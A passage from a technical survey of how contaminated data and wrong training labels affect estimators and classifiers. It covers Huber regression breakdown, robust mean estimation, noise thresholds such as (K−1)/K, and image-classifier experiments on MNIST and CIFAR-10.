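At 5% contamination, the standard error levels off near the theoretical ceiling of √3.38, or 1.84, as the outliers move further away. At 18.75%, it keeps rising, and its last value is more than three times the ceiling of √136.4, or 11.7, even though 18.75% is below the breakdown point. This is probably because the simulated datasets are small. Each error is an outlier with probability 18.75%, so a dataset of 500 has 94 outliers on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. The critical number is about 96, so nearly four in ten simulated datasets would have been past the threshold.

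The classical estimator has no such breakdown because the feedback disappears when m, the number of observations per parameter, is large. At 18.75% contamination, the variance without feedback, v, is 1.97. Feedback raises it only to 2.01 when m is 100, but multiplies it by about 60 when m is two. As m tends to infinity, the variance stays finite for every ε below 100%. The next table gives the contamination level at which I(F*) equals 1/m, calculated from Huber's equations.

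| Observations per parameter (m) | Critical corrupted fraction |
|---|---|
| 2 | 19.3% |
| 3 | 31.8% |
| 5 | 45.9% |
| 10 | 61.0% |
| 100 | 87.5% |

The crystallographers' rule of five thus corresponds to a limit of 46%. Levels above 50% are consistent with the breakdown point of the median, which assumes an adversary that puts all the bad values on one side. Here the adversary doesn't know the inputs. A bad response pulls a given coefficient up if the input is positive and down if it is negative, so most of the pulls cancel.

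The table also applies to least absolute deviations, which has the same critical curve as the Huber estimator. Near the critical level, the best cut-off c shrinks towards zero, which turns the Huber loss into the absolute loss. When contamination is below the threshold, tuning c lowers the variance, but it cannot move the threshold. Donoho and Montanari prove their result only for the Huber family, and only for m above a constant, which they estimate numerically at about 1.57. They note that other estimators could be dramatically more robust in the region where Huber estimators fail.

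### Means and principal components

Having many parameters doesn't always produce such a threshold. Suppose the task is to estimate the mean of p-dimensional normal data with variance 1 in every direction, under Huber's contamination model. Taking the median of each coordinate separately works badly. At 10% contamination, each median can be off by 0.14, so with 100 coordinates the estimate can be 1.4 away from the true mean.

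Tukey's median avoids this accumulation. It defines the depth of a point as the smallest share of the data on one side of any plane through it, and picks the deepest point. Chen, Gao and Ren (2017) prove in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* that its squared error is at most a constant times the larger of p/n and ε², apart from a small allowance for unlucky samples. They also prove that no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The distance from the true mean is of order √(p/n) or ε, whichever is larger. With n = 10,000 observations in p = 100 dimensions, √(p/n) is 0.1, so contamination well below 10% adds little to the sampling error. Above 10%, the guaranteed error grows in proportion to ε. The guarantee holds for contamination up to just below one third, the breakdown point of Tukey's median.

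Tukey's median is very hard to compute in high dimensions, but faster algorithms followed in 2016. One approach, filtering, uses the fact that outliers cannot move the mean far without also increasing the variance. If a fraction ε of the points lies at a distance D in some direction, it moves the mean by about εD and adds about εD² to the variance in that direction. Suppose the algorithm finds the direction with the largest variance and removes suspicious points until the excess variance is at most the normal variance σ². The remaining outliers then lie at most about σ/√ε away and shift the mean by at most about σ√ε. This bound grows as a power law with no threshold, from 0.1σ at 1% contamination to 0.2σ at 4%.

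*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) reports that, for data with limited tails, the error of an algorithm by Lai and co-workers shrinks like √ε as the contamination level ε falls. For normally distributed data, the error of the algorithms by Diakonikolas and co-workers is nearly proportional to ε. Neither guarantee applies when most of the data is bad.

Principal components are the directions in which data vary most, and analysts usually compute them from the covariance matrix. With ordinary methods, a single remote outlier can determine the first component. Chen and colleagues prove that a depth-based estimate of the covariance matrix has the same error rate as Tukey's median, so it also degrades in proportion to ε. The components also degrade steadily if their variances are well separated, because the first component turns by an angle of roughly the covariance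 error divided by the gap between the two largest variances. If those variances are 2 and 1.9, however, an error of 0.1 can make the two components swap places. Charikar and colleagues credit Xu, Caramanis and Mannor with a 2010 version of principal component analysis that withstands arbitrary outliers as long as they are a minority.

Another family of covariance estimators does have a limit that falls with dimension. *Breakdown Properties of the M-Estimators of Multivariate Scatter* (Tyler, 1986) showed that in p dimensions, M-estimators of the covariance matrix break down at a corrupted fraction of 1/(p+1) or less, which is about 9% in 10 dimensions and 1% in 100. These estimators cap the influence of each point at some value K, which must be larger than p because the average influence over all points equals p. In clean data this average is spread over all p directions, about 1 for each.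 A fraction ε of remote points along a single line can contribute εK to one direction, and the estimate breaks down once that exceeds 1. Tyler also proves that an M-estimator with K = 2p has a breakdown point of about one half when the outliers are not concentrated in a line or plane through the centre. The low limit is therefore due to outliers that are concentrated in this way, which is possible only in several dimensions.

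### When most of the data are bad

Once half the data are corrupted, no single estimate of the mean is reliable. Charikar and colleagues study what a learner can still do if it may return a short list of answers, only one of which has to be right. They call this list-decodable learning, which Balcan and co-workers introduced in 2008.

Let α = 1−ε be the share of good data, and suppose the good data have variance at most σ² in every direction. Charikar and colleagues give an algorithm that outputs on the order of 1/α candidate means. With high probability, at least one is within a constant times σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the true mean, even if the adversary chose the bad points after seeing the good ones. Ignoring the constant, this error bound is 1.7σ when half the data are good, 5.5σ at 10% and 23σ at 1%, with no jump at one half. Intuitively, bad points close to the good ones can do little harm,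 while bad points far away form separate clusters, which only add candidates to the list. If at least 51% of the data are good, one candidate is enough.

The limit of one half therefore comes from requiring a single answer. A learner with a few examples known to be genuine can also overcome it, because the number of such examples needed to choose from a list of answers grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) cites ten later papers with list-decodable algorithms for other statistical problems, but the original guarantee is of little use for classification. For a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss, the bound is so loose that a model whose predictions don't depend on its inputs satisfies it.

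Regression can give a single accurate estimate even when most responses are bad, provided that the adversary chooses the errors without seeing the inputs. In *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020) assume that the adversary fixes all the errors before the inputs are drawn, and that only a fraction α of the errors are at most 1 in size. For normally distributed inputs, they prove that the squared error of Huber regression with p parameters and n samples is at most a constant times p/(α²n), once n exceeds a constant times p/α². As n grows, the estimated coefficients therefore converge to the true values even if 99% of the responses are bad.

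A rough count explains why. The good responses all pull the estimate towards the truth, with a total force of order αn. The bad ones pull in random directions because their errors are unrelated to the inputs, so their combined force is of order √n in each of the p directions and √(pn) overall. The good responses outweigh the bad ones when αn is larger than √(pn), that is, when α is larger than √(p/n). D'Orsi and colleagues show that when α is at or below √(p/n), no estimator can guarantee an error that tends to zero.

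The exact thresholds of Donoho and Montanari agree with this scaling. When the number of observations per parameter, m, is large, Huber's equations give a critical share of good data of about 1.25/√m, or 12.5% at m = 100. *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* (2021) extends the approach to principal components and to regressions with only a few nonzero coefficients.

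Cancellation fails if only a few observations carry information about some coefficient. Suppose a regression includes an indicator for a disease that only five patients have. If 90% of the responses are bad, there is a 59% chance that all five patients' responses are bad, in which case the coefficient can't be estimated from the data. For this reason, d'Orsi and colleagues require every combination of inputs to be spread over many observations.

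### How the adversary changes the limit

With 100 observations per parameter, Huber regression withstands up to 87.5% outliers if the adversary places them without seeing the inputs. If the adversary sees the inputs before corrupting the responses, no method can guarantee a single answer once half of the responses are corrupted, and d'Orsi and colleagues note that the error in this setting tends to zero only if the share of outliers does too. If the adversary can also change the inputs, one corrupted observation is enough to make Huber regression fail. The Huber loss limits the influence of a large error in the response, but an observation's pull on a coefficient is also proportional to its input, which can be arbitrarily large.

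The critical contamination level therefore depends on the estimator and the adversary as well as on the number of observations per parameter. Random labelling errors resemble the blind adversary more than one that sees the data, which is a reason to expect large models to tolerate many of them. The exact curves assume more observations than parameters, so they do not carry over to deep networks, which often have more parameters than training examples.

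## Why random wrong labels do little harm until they outvote the right one

A wrong number can be arbitrarily large, but a wrong label can only be one of a fixed list of classes. It does harm by helping a wrong class become more common than the right one. Suppose annotators label 60% of dog pictures correctly and spread their errors evenly over nine other animals. Each of those animals then gets only about 4.4% of the labels. "Dog" is still the most frequent label, or plurality label, so a learner that predicts the plurality label gets these pictures right.

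### Errors spread evenly over the other classes

With K classes, symmetric noise spreads a fraction ε of wrong labels evenly over the K−1 other classes. For some input, let m be the probability that its true class is k. The noisy label can be k in two ways. Either the true class is k and the label survived, which has probability m(1−ε), or the true class is a different one and the error happened to land on k, which has probability (1−m)ε/(K−1). The sum is

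m(1 − Kε/(K−1)) + ε/(K−1),

a formula that Oyen, Kucer and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, use to locate what they call the tipping point. The noise multiplies every class's probability by the same factor and then adds the same amount to each. As long as the factor is positive, the ranking of the classes cannot change.

Suppose a blurred picture in a ten-class problem is a dog with probability 0.7, a wolf with probability 0.2 and a fox with probability 0.1. With 60% wrong labels, the factor is 1/3 and the added amount is 0.067. The probabilities become 0.30 for dog, 0.13 for wolf, 0.10 for fox and 0.067 for each of the other seven classes. Dog has a smaller lead but is still the most probable label.

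The factor reaches zero at ε = (K−1)/K, where every class has probability 1/K and the labels carry no information about the input. This threshold is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. Beyond it the factor is negative and the ranking reverses, so the true class becomes the least common label. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) point out in *Label Noise* that the best classifier for the noisy labels changes abruptly as ε crosses the threshold, from agreeing with the best classifier for the clean labels at every input to agreeing with it at none.

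This argument assumes a learner flexible enough to represent the noisy probabilities. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) proves a version for learners restricted to any set of classifiers. The proof requires a loss whose values over all K possible labels always sum to the same constant. A classifier's average loss on noisy labels is then a constant plus (1 − Kε/(K−1)) times its average loss on clean labels, so the classifier with the lowest clean loss also has the lowest noisy loss, as long as ε is below the same threshold. The error count and the mean absolute error meet this requirement, but cross-entropy, the usual loss for training deep networks, does not. A fully flexible model trained with cross-entropy on unlimited data would still rank the classes correctly, because the noisy probabilities minimise the loss, but a restricted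 model has no such guarantee.

### Errors that go to only a few classes

Class-dependent noise can have a lower threshold. If the errors from each class go in equal shares to only s other classes, each wrong label has probability ε/s. The true label stays in front as long as 1−ε is larger than ε/s, so the threshold is

ε = s/(s+1).

With s = 1, the pair noise of the first section, the threshold is 50% regardless of the number of classes. It rises to 67% for s = 2 and 83% for s = 5. With s = K−1, the noise is symmetric again.

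Oyen and colleagues apply this threshold to data in general, but it is exact only if the classes do not overlap, meaning that each input can belong to only one class. Suppose there are three classes, and a fraction ε of dogs get the label "wolf", the same fraction of wolves get "fox", and the same fraction of foxes get "dog". For a picture with probability a of being a dog, b of being a wolf and c of being a fox, where a is the largest, "wolf" overtakes "dog" at

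ε = (a−b)/((a−b) + (a−c)).

For an unmistakable dog, b and c are zero and the formula gives a limit of 50% wrong labels. If the picture is 50% dog, 40% wolf and 10% fox, "wolf" overtakes "dog" at only 20%. If it is 50% dog, 10% wolf and 40% fox, the mislabelled foxes add to the count for "dog", which remains the most common label until 80%. The limit therefore depends on how each picture is ambiguous. As the share of wrong labels rises, average accuracy falls gradually in a dataset with many ambiguous pictures, while a dataset of mostly clear pictures loses nearly all of its accuracy when close to 50% of the labels are wrong.

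Zhu and colleagues prove that if the classes do not overlap, the noise leaves the best classifier unchanged exactly when the true label is the most common one for every class and every input. If the classes may overlap arbitrarily, only noise that spreads its errors evenly over the other classes is always harmless. Its error rate may vary from input to input, as long as it stays below (K−1)/K everywhere, where K is the number of classes. Ghosh and colleagues' result on class-dependent noise also requires classes that a classifier can separate perfectly. They call this condition restrictive, but report that losses of their type performed well in experiments that did not meet it.

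With two classes, overlap does damage as soon as the error rates differ. Say 40% of cats get the label "dog" and 20% of dogs get the label "cat". A picture that is a dog with probability d gets the label "dog" with probability 0.4 + 0.4d, which exceeds one half once d is above 0.25. A learner that follows the noisy majority therefore says "dog" for every picture with a 25% to 50% chance of being one. At the lower end of that range it is wrong 75% of the time, where the best possible classifier would be wrong 25% of the time. A 1992 theorem by Gábor Lugosi covers the general case. For error rates α and β below one half, the final error is at most

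1 + 2|α−β|/(1 − 2max(α,β))

times the lowest possible one, which is three times in this example. The bound grows steadily from the first difference between α and β and has no flat part.

### Clean and noisy accuracy

Even where the threshold is exact, it appears only in accuracy on clean test labels. If the classes do not overlap, a model that always predicts the plurality label has perfect clean accuracy up to the threshold, but its accuracy on equally noisy test labels falls linearly, as 1−ε.

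Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, derive a curve instead. They assume that a network of sufficient capacity reproduces the noise, so that on new images from a class its predictions have the same distribution as the noisy labels. The prediction and the test label then agree if both are correct, with probability (1−ε)², or if both are wrong in the same way, which adds ε²/(K−1). The noisy accuracy is the quadratic

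(1−ε)² + ε²/(K−1).

They report that it fits a 2017 experiment by Zhang and co-workers. But a network that behaves this way predicts the true class with probability only 1−ε, so its clean accuracy falls in a straight line from the first wrong label, with no threshold. The table compares the two models for ten non-overlapping classes and unlimited data.

| Corrupted fraction | Clean accuracy, plurality label | Noisy accuracy, plurality label | Clean accuracy, noise reproduced | Noisy accuracy, noise reproduced |
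|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| 40% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 38% |
| 60% | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 100% | 20% | 20% | 11% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Oyen and colleagues claim that the best possible classifier has an accuracy on noisy labels that is quadratic in the noise rate and an accuracy on clean labels that stays flat. No single model can have both. Their proof of the quadratic assumes that predictions are drawn at random from the noisy label probabilities, but the best classifier always picks the most likely class. Which column a real network resembles depends largely on whether it memorises its wrong labels, which a later section discusses.

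Their curve for clean accuracy is logistic, flat at first and then steep around the threshold, but its steepness depends on a constant b that they describe as arbitrary, so it can't be used to predict how sharply accuracy falls. The constant comes from replacing the all-or-nothing choice of the most likely class with a smooth approximation. For their chart they set b to e<sup>50</sup>. With ten classes and a true class of probability 0.9, the curve then drops from nine tenths to one tenth of its height over about 10 percentage points of noise. Setting b to e<sup>500</sup> would shrink that range to 1 point, and e<sup>5</sup> would stretch it to 99. The formula also puts accuracy at half its initial value at the threshold, although all ten classes are tied there and a guess would be right only one time in ten. With unlimited data, accuracy drops in a single step at the threshold. In practice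 the drop is spread over a range of noise levels, and the width of that range depends on how many labels the learner can compare.

### Counting the labels of neighbouring examples

A nearest-neighbour classifier makes that number explicit. It finds the v training examples most similar to a new input and predicts their most common label. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) propose in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* that convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, behave in much the same way. When they trained networks on noisy labels, the output probabilities for a test image resembled the shares of each label among similar training images, so the label with the highest probability was usually the most common one among those images.

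If each neighbour has label j with probability q<sub>j</sub>, independently of the others, and class 1 is the correct one, the prediction is right with probability

Q = Σ v!/(n<sub>1</sub>! n<sub>2</sub>! … n<sub>K</sub>!) × q<sub>1</sub><sup>n<sub>1</sub></sup> × q<sub>2</sub><sup>n<sub>2</sub></sup> × … × q<sub>K</sub><sup>n<sub>K</sub></sup>.

Here n<sub>j</sub> is the number of neighbours with label j, and the sum runs over every way of dividing v neighbours among the K labels in which n<sub>1</sub> is larger than every other count. With two classes, this is the chance that more than half of the neighbours have the correct label. The table gives this probability for unambiguous inputs.

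| Corrupted fraction | 1 neighbour | 11 neighbours | 101 neighbours | 1,001 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.92 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| 45% | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.84 | over 0.99 |
| 49% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

With a single neighbour, accuracy is 1−ε and there is no threshold. With 101 neighbours, the chance of a correct prediction falls from 90% to 10% as the noise rate rises through a range of about 13 percentage points centred on 50%. As in the toy example of the first section, the width of this range shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so this is a true threshold. But enlarging the neighbourhood in a fixed dataset eventually brings in examples of other classes. The threshold sharpens only if the dataset grows too, so that even a large neighbourhood contains only similar inputs.

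With more classes, a larger share of the labels can be wrong before a wrong label outvotes the correct one. With ten classes and 60% wrong labels, the correct label appears on average 40 times among 101 neighbours, and each wrong label about 7 times. This tolerance depends on the errors being independent, which they are not under feature-dependent noise, as the experiments in the next section show.

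Drory and colleagues regard their formula as a first-order approximation for networks. They also stopped training early, using accuracy on held-out data to decide when, because a network that memorises wrong labels may be less resistant to noise.

Their noise levels need converting before anyone compares them with the (K−1)/K threshold. A share γ of their examples gets a uniformly random label, which may be the true one, so the fraction that is really wrong is

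ε = γ(K−1)/K.

Their 90% noise means 81% wrong labels with ten classes, but only 45% with two. On this scale the threshold is γ = 100% for any number of classes, because even a few untouched labels put the true class slightly ahead. Drory and colleagues report a noticeable drop in accuracy on ten-class data before that threshold, as γ approaches 90%. At 81% wrong labels, the true label is still about twice as common as any other, at 19% against 9%. But a neighbourhood of 11 examples then has, on average, only two correct labels and one of each wrong label, and chance can easily reverse that lead.

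Another convention is to count the random labels added for each correct one. Rolnick and co-workers added up to 100 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At 100, 99% of the labels are random. If the random labels are drawn evenly from all ten digits, 89.1% of all labels are wrong, still just below the threshold.

### The price in data

The nearest-neighbour table shows that the right label can lead on average and still lose the vote in a small sample. With two classes and v neighbours, its average lead is v(1−2ε) votes, and chance typically shifts that lead by up to about √v in either direction. The average lead is larger than this shift once v exceeds 1/(1−2ε)², which is 25 at 40% noise and 2,500 at 49%.

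The same factor applies to learning in general. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, study a learner that chooses from a finite list of yes-or-no rules, one of which is exactly right. Their example is a customs official learning to recognise smugglers. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels. A rule that is wrong on a fraction t of travellers disagrees with a noisy label with probability

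t(1−ε) + (1−t)ε = ε + t(1−2ε),

while the correct rule disagrees with probability ε. The learner has to detect a gap of t(1−2ε) between the two.

Suppose the official wants to rule out any rule that is wrong on 20% of travellers. With perfect labels, such a rule disagrees with 20% of the examples and the correct rule with none. At 40% noise, the rates are 44% and 40%, and at 49% noise they are 49.4% and 49%. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of the gap, which gives the factor 1/(1−2ε)². *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, any method needs on the order of d/(t(½−ε)²) examples, where d measures the flexibility of the set of rules.

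For K classes, Zhu and colleagues prove nearly matching upper and lower limits on the unavoidable extra error. Both are proportional to 1/(κ√n), where n is the number of examples and κ is the share of the true class's lead that remains after the noise. The amount of data needed to reach a given error therefore grows like 1/κ². For symmetric noise, κ is 1 − Kε/(K−1), the factor from the start of this section. The table gives the resulting multiples of the data needed with clean labels.

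| Corrupted fraction | Two classes | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 40% | 25 | 3.2 |
| 45% | 100 | 4.0 |
| 49% | 2,500 | 4.8 |
| 80% | beyond the threshold | 81 |
| 89% | beyond the threshold | 8,100 |

A dataset of fixed size can therefore tolerate less noise than the theoretical limit. With two classes, a dataset 100 times as large as clean labels would require can tolerate about 45% noise.

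This all depends on the errors being random. Angluin and Laird contrast their result with one by Kearns and Li, in which an adversary controls a fraction of the examples and chooses both their inputs and their labels. For a wide range of rule sets, no algorithm can then guarantee an error rate at or below that fraction. A learner aiming for 1% error can in principle succeed when 49% of the labels are randomly wrong, but not when an adversary controls 1% of the examples.

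### What a theorem about deep networks assumes

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) extends the (K−1)/K threshold to neural networks. It proves that a consistent network trained on symmetric noise below this threshold approaches the lowest possible error on clean data as the number of examples grows, without any special treatment of the noise. An earlier guarantee, for networks with one hidden layer and early stopping, covered noise only up to 1/(4(K−1)), or 2.8% for ten classes.

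The proof relies mostly on the network being "consistent", which means that its estimated probabilities for the noisy labels converge to the true ones as the dataset grows, on average over inputs. For a clear picture of a dog in a two-class problem with 40% noise, the outputs must approach 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for the other class. The rest of the proof is the ranking argument, since correct probabilities for the noisy labels also identify the most likely class.

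Priebe and colleagues rely on earlier proofs of consistency for fully connected and convolutional networks with fewer parameters than training examples. A 2022 result by Drews and Kohler covers some networks with more parameters than examples, but only with a suitable starting point, step size and number of training steps. An ordinary network trained until it assigns a probability close to 1 to every label in its training set, right or wrong, does not necessarily meet these conditions. Priebe and colleagues did not enforce consistency in their own experiments, but their convolutional networks still performed well until close to the threshold.

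Consistency is sufficient for this kind of robustness but not necessary. Priebe and colleagues cite a type of decision tree that tolerates noise up to the same limit although it is not consistent for all data. They also cite AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. AdaBoost is consistent if training stops at the right time, but otherwise it can be very sensitive to symmetric noise. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) reports simulations of three simpler methods, nearest neighbours, support vector machines and linear discriminant analysis. With 30% of the labels wrong, all three seemed to approach the lowest possible error, provided that the classes were equally common.

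The theorem describes only the limit of unlimited data and gives no sample size at which a network gets close to that limit. A network that fails at 70% noise on 50,000 images from ten classes would therefore not contradict the theorem.

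## Experiments on image classifiers trained with wrong labels

Researchers need experiments to find out how much wrong labels reduce a network's accuracy when the dataset is of ordinary size. They usually corrupt some of the training labels in a standard image collection, train a network on the result, and measure its accuracy on correctly labeled test images.

### A hundred random labels for every correct one

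Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept all the correct labels and diluted them. Each training image appeared once with its correct label and α more times with labels drawn at random from all K classes. Some random labels are right by luck, so the corrupted fraction is

ε = α/(1+α) × (K−1)/K.

The table shows the results of their best network for MNIST, the handwritten digits from the last section, and for two harder collections. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and ImageNet contains larger photographs of a thousand classes. The ImageNet figure is top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the network's five highest-ranked classes.

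| Dataset | Network | Random labels per clean label | Corrupted fraction | Limit (K−1)/K | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4-layer convolutional | 100 | 89.1% | 90% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 101-layer residual | 10 | 81.8% | 90% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 18-layer residual | 5 | 83.3% | 99.9% | 70% (top-5) |

At the highest noise level on MNIST, the true digit gets about 11 of every 101 labels and each wrong digit about 10. This lead of about one label in a hundred was enough for 91% accuracy, which is consistent with a threshold at 90% wrong labels. The experiment cannot show whether accuracy collapses beyond that threshold, because one in ten random labels is correct by chance, so adding more of them brings the share of wrong labels closer to 90% but never above it.

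Oyen and colleagues did cross the limit, in a much simpler problem. They generated two-dimensional data from up to ten overlapping classes, with 100 training examples per class, and trained a network with two hidden layers of ten units each. They raised the share of wrong labels from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Clean accuracy stayed high until the share reached about (K−1)/K, where K is the number of classes, and then fell steeply. The position of the drop changed with K, as the theory predicts, but the steps were too coarse to measure how steep the drop was.

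The choice of network also matters. On MNIST with 100 random labels per clean one, a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only 40% accuracy, while the convolutional network reached 91%. On CIFAR-10, the large residual network lost accuracy more slowly than smaller convolutional ones. The correct label outnumbered each wrong label by the same margin in every case, so something other than the label counts must have made the weaker networks less accurate.

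Rolnick and colleagues tested whether repeating images made the task easier, since a network could memorise one wrong label for each of many pictures but not 101 contradictory labels for the same picture. They used 2,500 clean MNIST labels and took the noisy examples either from the same 2,500 images or from the rest of the dataset. The results were essentially identical. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the second version allows at most 23 noisy examples per clean one, and the test does not extend to the highest noise levels.

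These results seemed to contradict another 2017 experiment, in which Zhang and co-workers found that networks trained on random labels generalise poorly. The results differ partly because the experimenters held different quantities fixed. Corrupting 81.8% of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 leaves about 9,100 correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues reached the same corrupted fraction by adding wrongly labelled examples while keeping all 50,000 correct ones. They found that losing correct examples did more harm than gaining wrong ones.

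### How much more data the noise costs

One experiment measured how many correct labels a convolutional network needs by training it on different amounts of MNIST data. The network needed 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were 10 random labels per clean label, and 10,000 when there were 50. Beyond those amounts, extra data added little, and given enough data the network reached similar accuracy at every noise level.

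These two results closely match the theory in the last section, which predicts that the total number of examples needed grows like 1/κ², where κ is the share of the true label's lead that remains after the noise. With α random labels per clean one, κ is 1/(1+α), so going from α = 10 to α = 50 should multiply the total by (51/11)², or about 21. The actual total rose from 22,000 to 510,000 examples, a factor of 23. For clean labels alone, the predicted factor is 4.6 and the actual factor is 5. Rolnick and colleagues report the same pattern across their noise levels, with the number of clean labels needed growing slightly faster than in proportion to α.

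The failure point also moves as the dataset grows. With 2,000 clean labels, accuracy falls to 90% when about 82% of the labels are wrong. With 10,000 clean labels, that share rises to about 88%, closer to the theoretical limit of 90% wrong labels. A genuine threshold should move this way, but two measurements are not enough to tell whether the drop also becomes steeper.

They explain why noise makes learning harder by looking at how networks are trained. Training computes a gradient, the change to the parameters that would most reduce the error, on a small batch of examples at a time. Gradients from random labels point in different directions and roughly cancel out, while those from correct labels add up, so across a large batch random labels weaken the training signal without changing its direction. In a small batch, the gradients from random labels cancel less completely. As they expected,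 raising the batch size from 32 to 256 made a small convolutional network more tolerant of noise on MNIST. They also simulated a batch of infinite size by replacing the random labels with their average effect on the loss, and accuracy then stopped falling as noise increased.

Lower learning rates, meaning smaller training steps, also worked better at higher noise. In the main experiments, the team trained a separate network at each of four learning rates for every noise level and kept the best. Someone who tuned the learning rate on clean data and kept it fixed would probably see accuracy fall at a lower noise level.

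### Errors that favour one wrong class

Random errors rarely fall evenly on all classes. In another MNIST experiment with 20 noisy labels per clean one, Rolnick and colleagues gradually made one wrong class more common until it appeared as often as the true class. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until the two classes were almost equally common. It made little difference whether the favoured wrong class was one the network often confused with the true class, though a randomly chosen class did, if anything, slightly more harm.

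Drory and colleagues tested the extreme case, pair noise. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared the results with their nearest-neighbour formula. Accuracy held up until close to 50% of the labels were wrong, after which the network learned the wrong class in place of the right one. When labels were redrawn evenly over all ten classes, accuracy dropped only near the 81% wrong labels mentioned in the last section.

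The two drops therefore occur roughly where the formula predicts. The network's outputs also support the formula. With 30% of CIFAR-10 labels redrawn, the formula's assumptions imply that 73% of the labels near a typical image are correct and 3% belong to each of the other nine classes, and the typical output probabilities were close to those shares. With pair noise, the outputs split mainly between the true class and its partner.

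The fit is less impressive for the exact shape of the curves. The formula needs a neighbourhood size, and nothing in a convolutional network determines what that size should be. The researchers plotted a family of curves for different sizes and found that the measured curve usually followed the family, with small deviations. They also searched sizes from 10 to 300 for the neighbourhood that best matched the network's output for each CIFAR-10 image, and the best size varied from image to image. All reasonable sizes put the drop for pair noise at 50%, so its location is a real prediction. The width of the drop depends on the size chosen, so a good match on width is weaker evidence.

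### Errors concentrated in one region

The errors so far did not depend on the individual picture, but some labeling mistakes do. Drory and colleagues give the example of an annotator who labels every poodle "cat". To imitate this, they used the internal features of a network trained on clean data to group similar images within each class into clusters, then gave every image in one cluster the same wrong label. With ten clusters per class, about 10% of labels were wrong, and with two clusters, about 50%.

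On MNIST, a network trained with 20% of the labels changed at random was still nearly 100% accurate. When the 20% of wrong labels were concentrated in clusters, accuracy fell to about 80%.

The reason is that almost every test image has neighbours of only one kind. If it falls in a clean region, its neighbours have correct labels and the prediction is right. If it falls in a corrupted region, they all have the same wrong label, and the network predicts that label with confidence. When a fraction ε of the training images lies in corrupted regions, about the same fraction of test images does too, so accuracy is

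1 − ε.

This line has no threshold, because each mislabelled cluster lowers accuracy by the same amount. More data from the same annotator would not help, since it would contain more poodles labelled "cat". The usual check on held-out examples would not reveal the problem either if the same annotator had labelled them, because the network would also label poodles "cat" and score nearly 100%.

Accuracy could fall below 1 − ε. If a learner predicts the most common label in each neighbourhood, an adversary needs to mislabel only slightly more than half of a cluster to make the learner misclassify all of it. The same number of wrong labels could therefore affect about twice as many images as mislabelling whole clusters would, reducing accuracy to about 1 − 2ε, or 60% when 20% of labels are wrong. This estimate assumes that the correct labels within each cluster all agree. Where classes overlap,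 fewer errors are enough.

Oyen and colleagues tested where such errors do the most damage. Using the same two-dimensional points as before, they made the chance of an error depend on a point's position. In one version, errors fell mainly on ambiguous points near the boundary between two classes; in another, mainly on the clearest examples, far from any boundary. Errors on the clearest examples significantly lowered accuracy when only 10% and 20% of labels were wrong, far below the threshold for random errors. A wrong label near a boundary shifts it slightly at most, while a group of wrong labels in the middle of a class can create a new region that the model assigns to the wrong class.

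They also tried a version in which every point was equally likely to be mislabelled but the wrong label was usually the most plausible alternative. The results were statistically indistinguishable from those with ordinary class-dependent noise. The damage therefore depended much more on which points were mislabelled than on which wrong labels they received.

The results were less dramatic on real photographs. For CIFAR-10, Oyen and colleagues gave each image a fingerprint, so that images that look alike had similar fingerprints. They made the label errors depend on how close an image's fingerprint was to the average fingerprints of other classes. The table shows the clean accuracy of a 32-layer residual network trained with MixUp, a method that blends pairs of images and their labels. The wrong labels come from either one or five other classes.

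| Corrupted fraction | Class-dependent, one class | Feature-dependent, one class | Class-dependent, five classes | Feature-dependent, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90.6% | 88.7% | 90.7% | 89.8% |
| 40% | 77.8% | 76.1% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| 60% | 12.3% | 41.8% | 76.0% | 60.2% |
| 80% | 5.2% | 11.0% | 28.2% | 25.4% |

When class-dependent errors all go to one other class, accuracy collapses between error rates of 40% and 60%, around the theoretical threshold of 50%. When they go to five classes, most of the loss comes between 60% and 80%, just below the threshold of 83%. Accuracy falls more gradually with feature-dependent errors. With one wrong class, it is slightly lower than under class-dependent errors at 20% and 40%, but much higher at 60%. This makes sense if errors are unevenly spread, because some groups of images would then have mostly wrong labels before the overall rate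 reaches 50%, and others would still have mostly correct labels after it.

At 20% wrong labels, results for the two kinds of noise differ by less than two points in this table, and by less than five for all the methods that Oyen and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 and the similar 100-class CIFAR-100. These gaps are much smaller than the sharp early losses in their artificial data. One likely reason is that the fingerprint method mainly mislabels images that resemble another class, and such errors do less harm. Another is that all of these networks used some method to counter the noise, so the table does not show how an ordinary network would have performed.

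### Mistakes by human annotators

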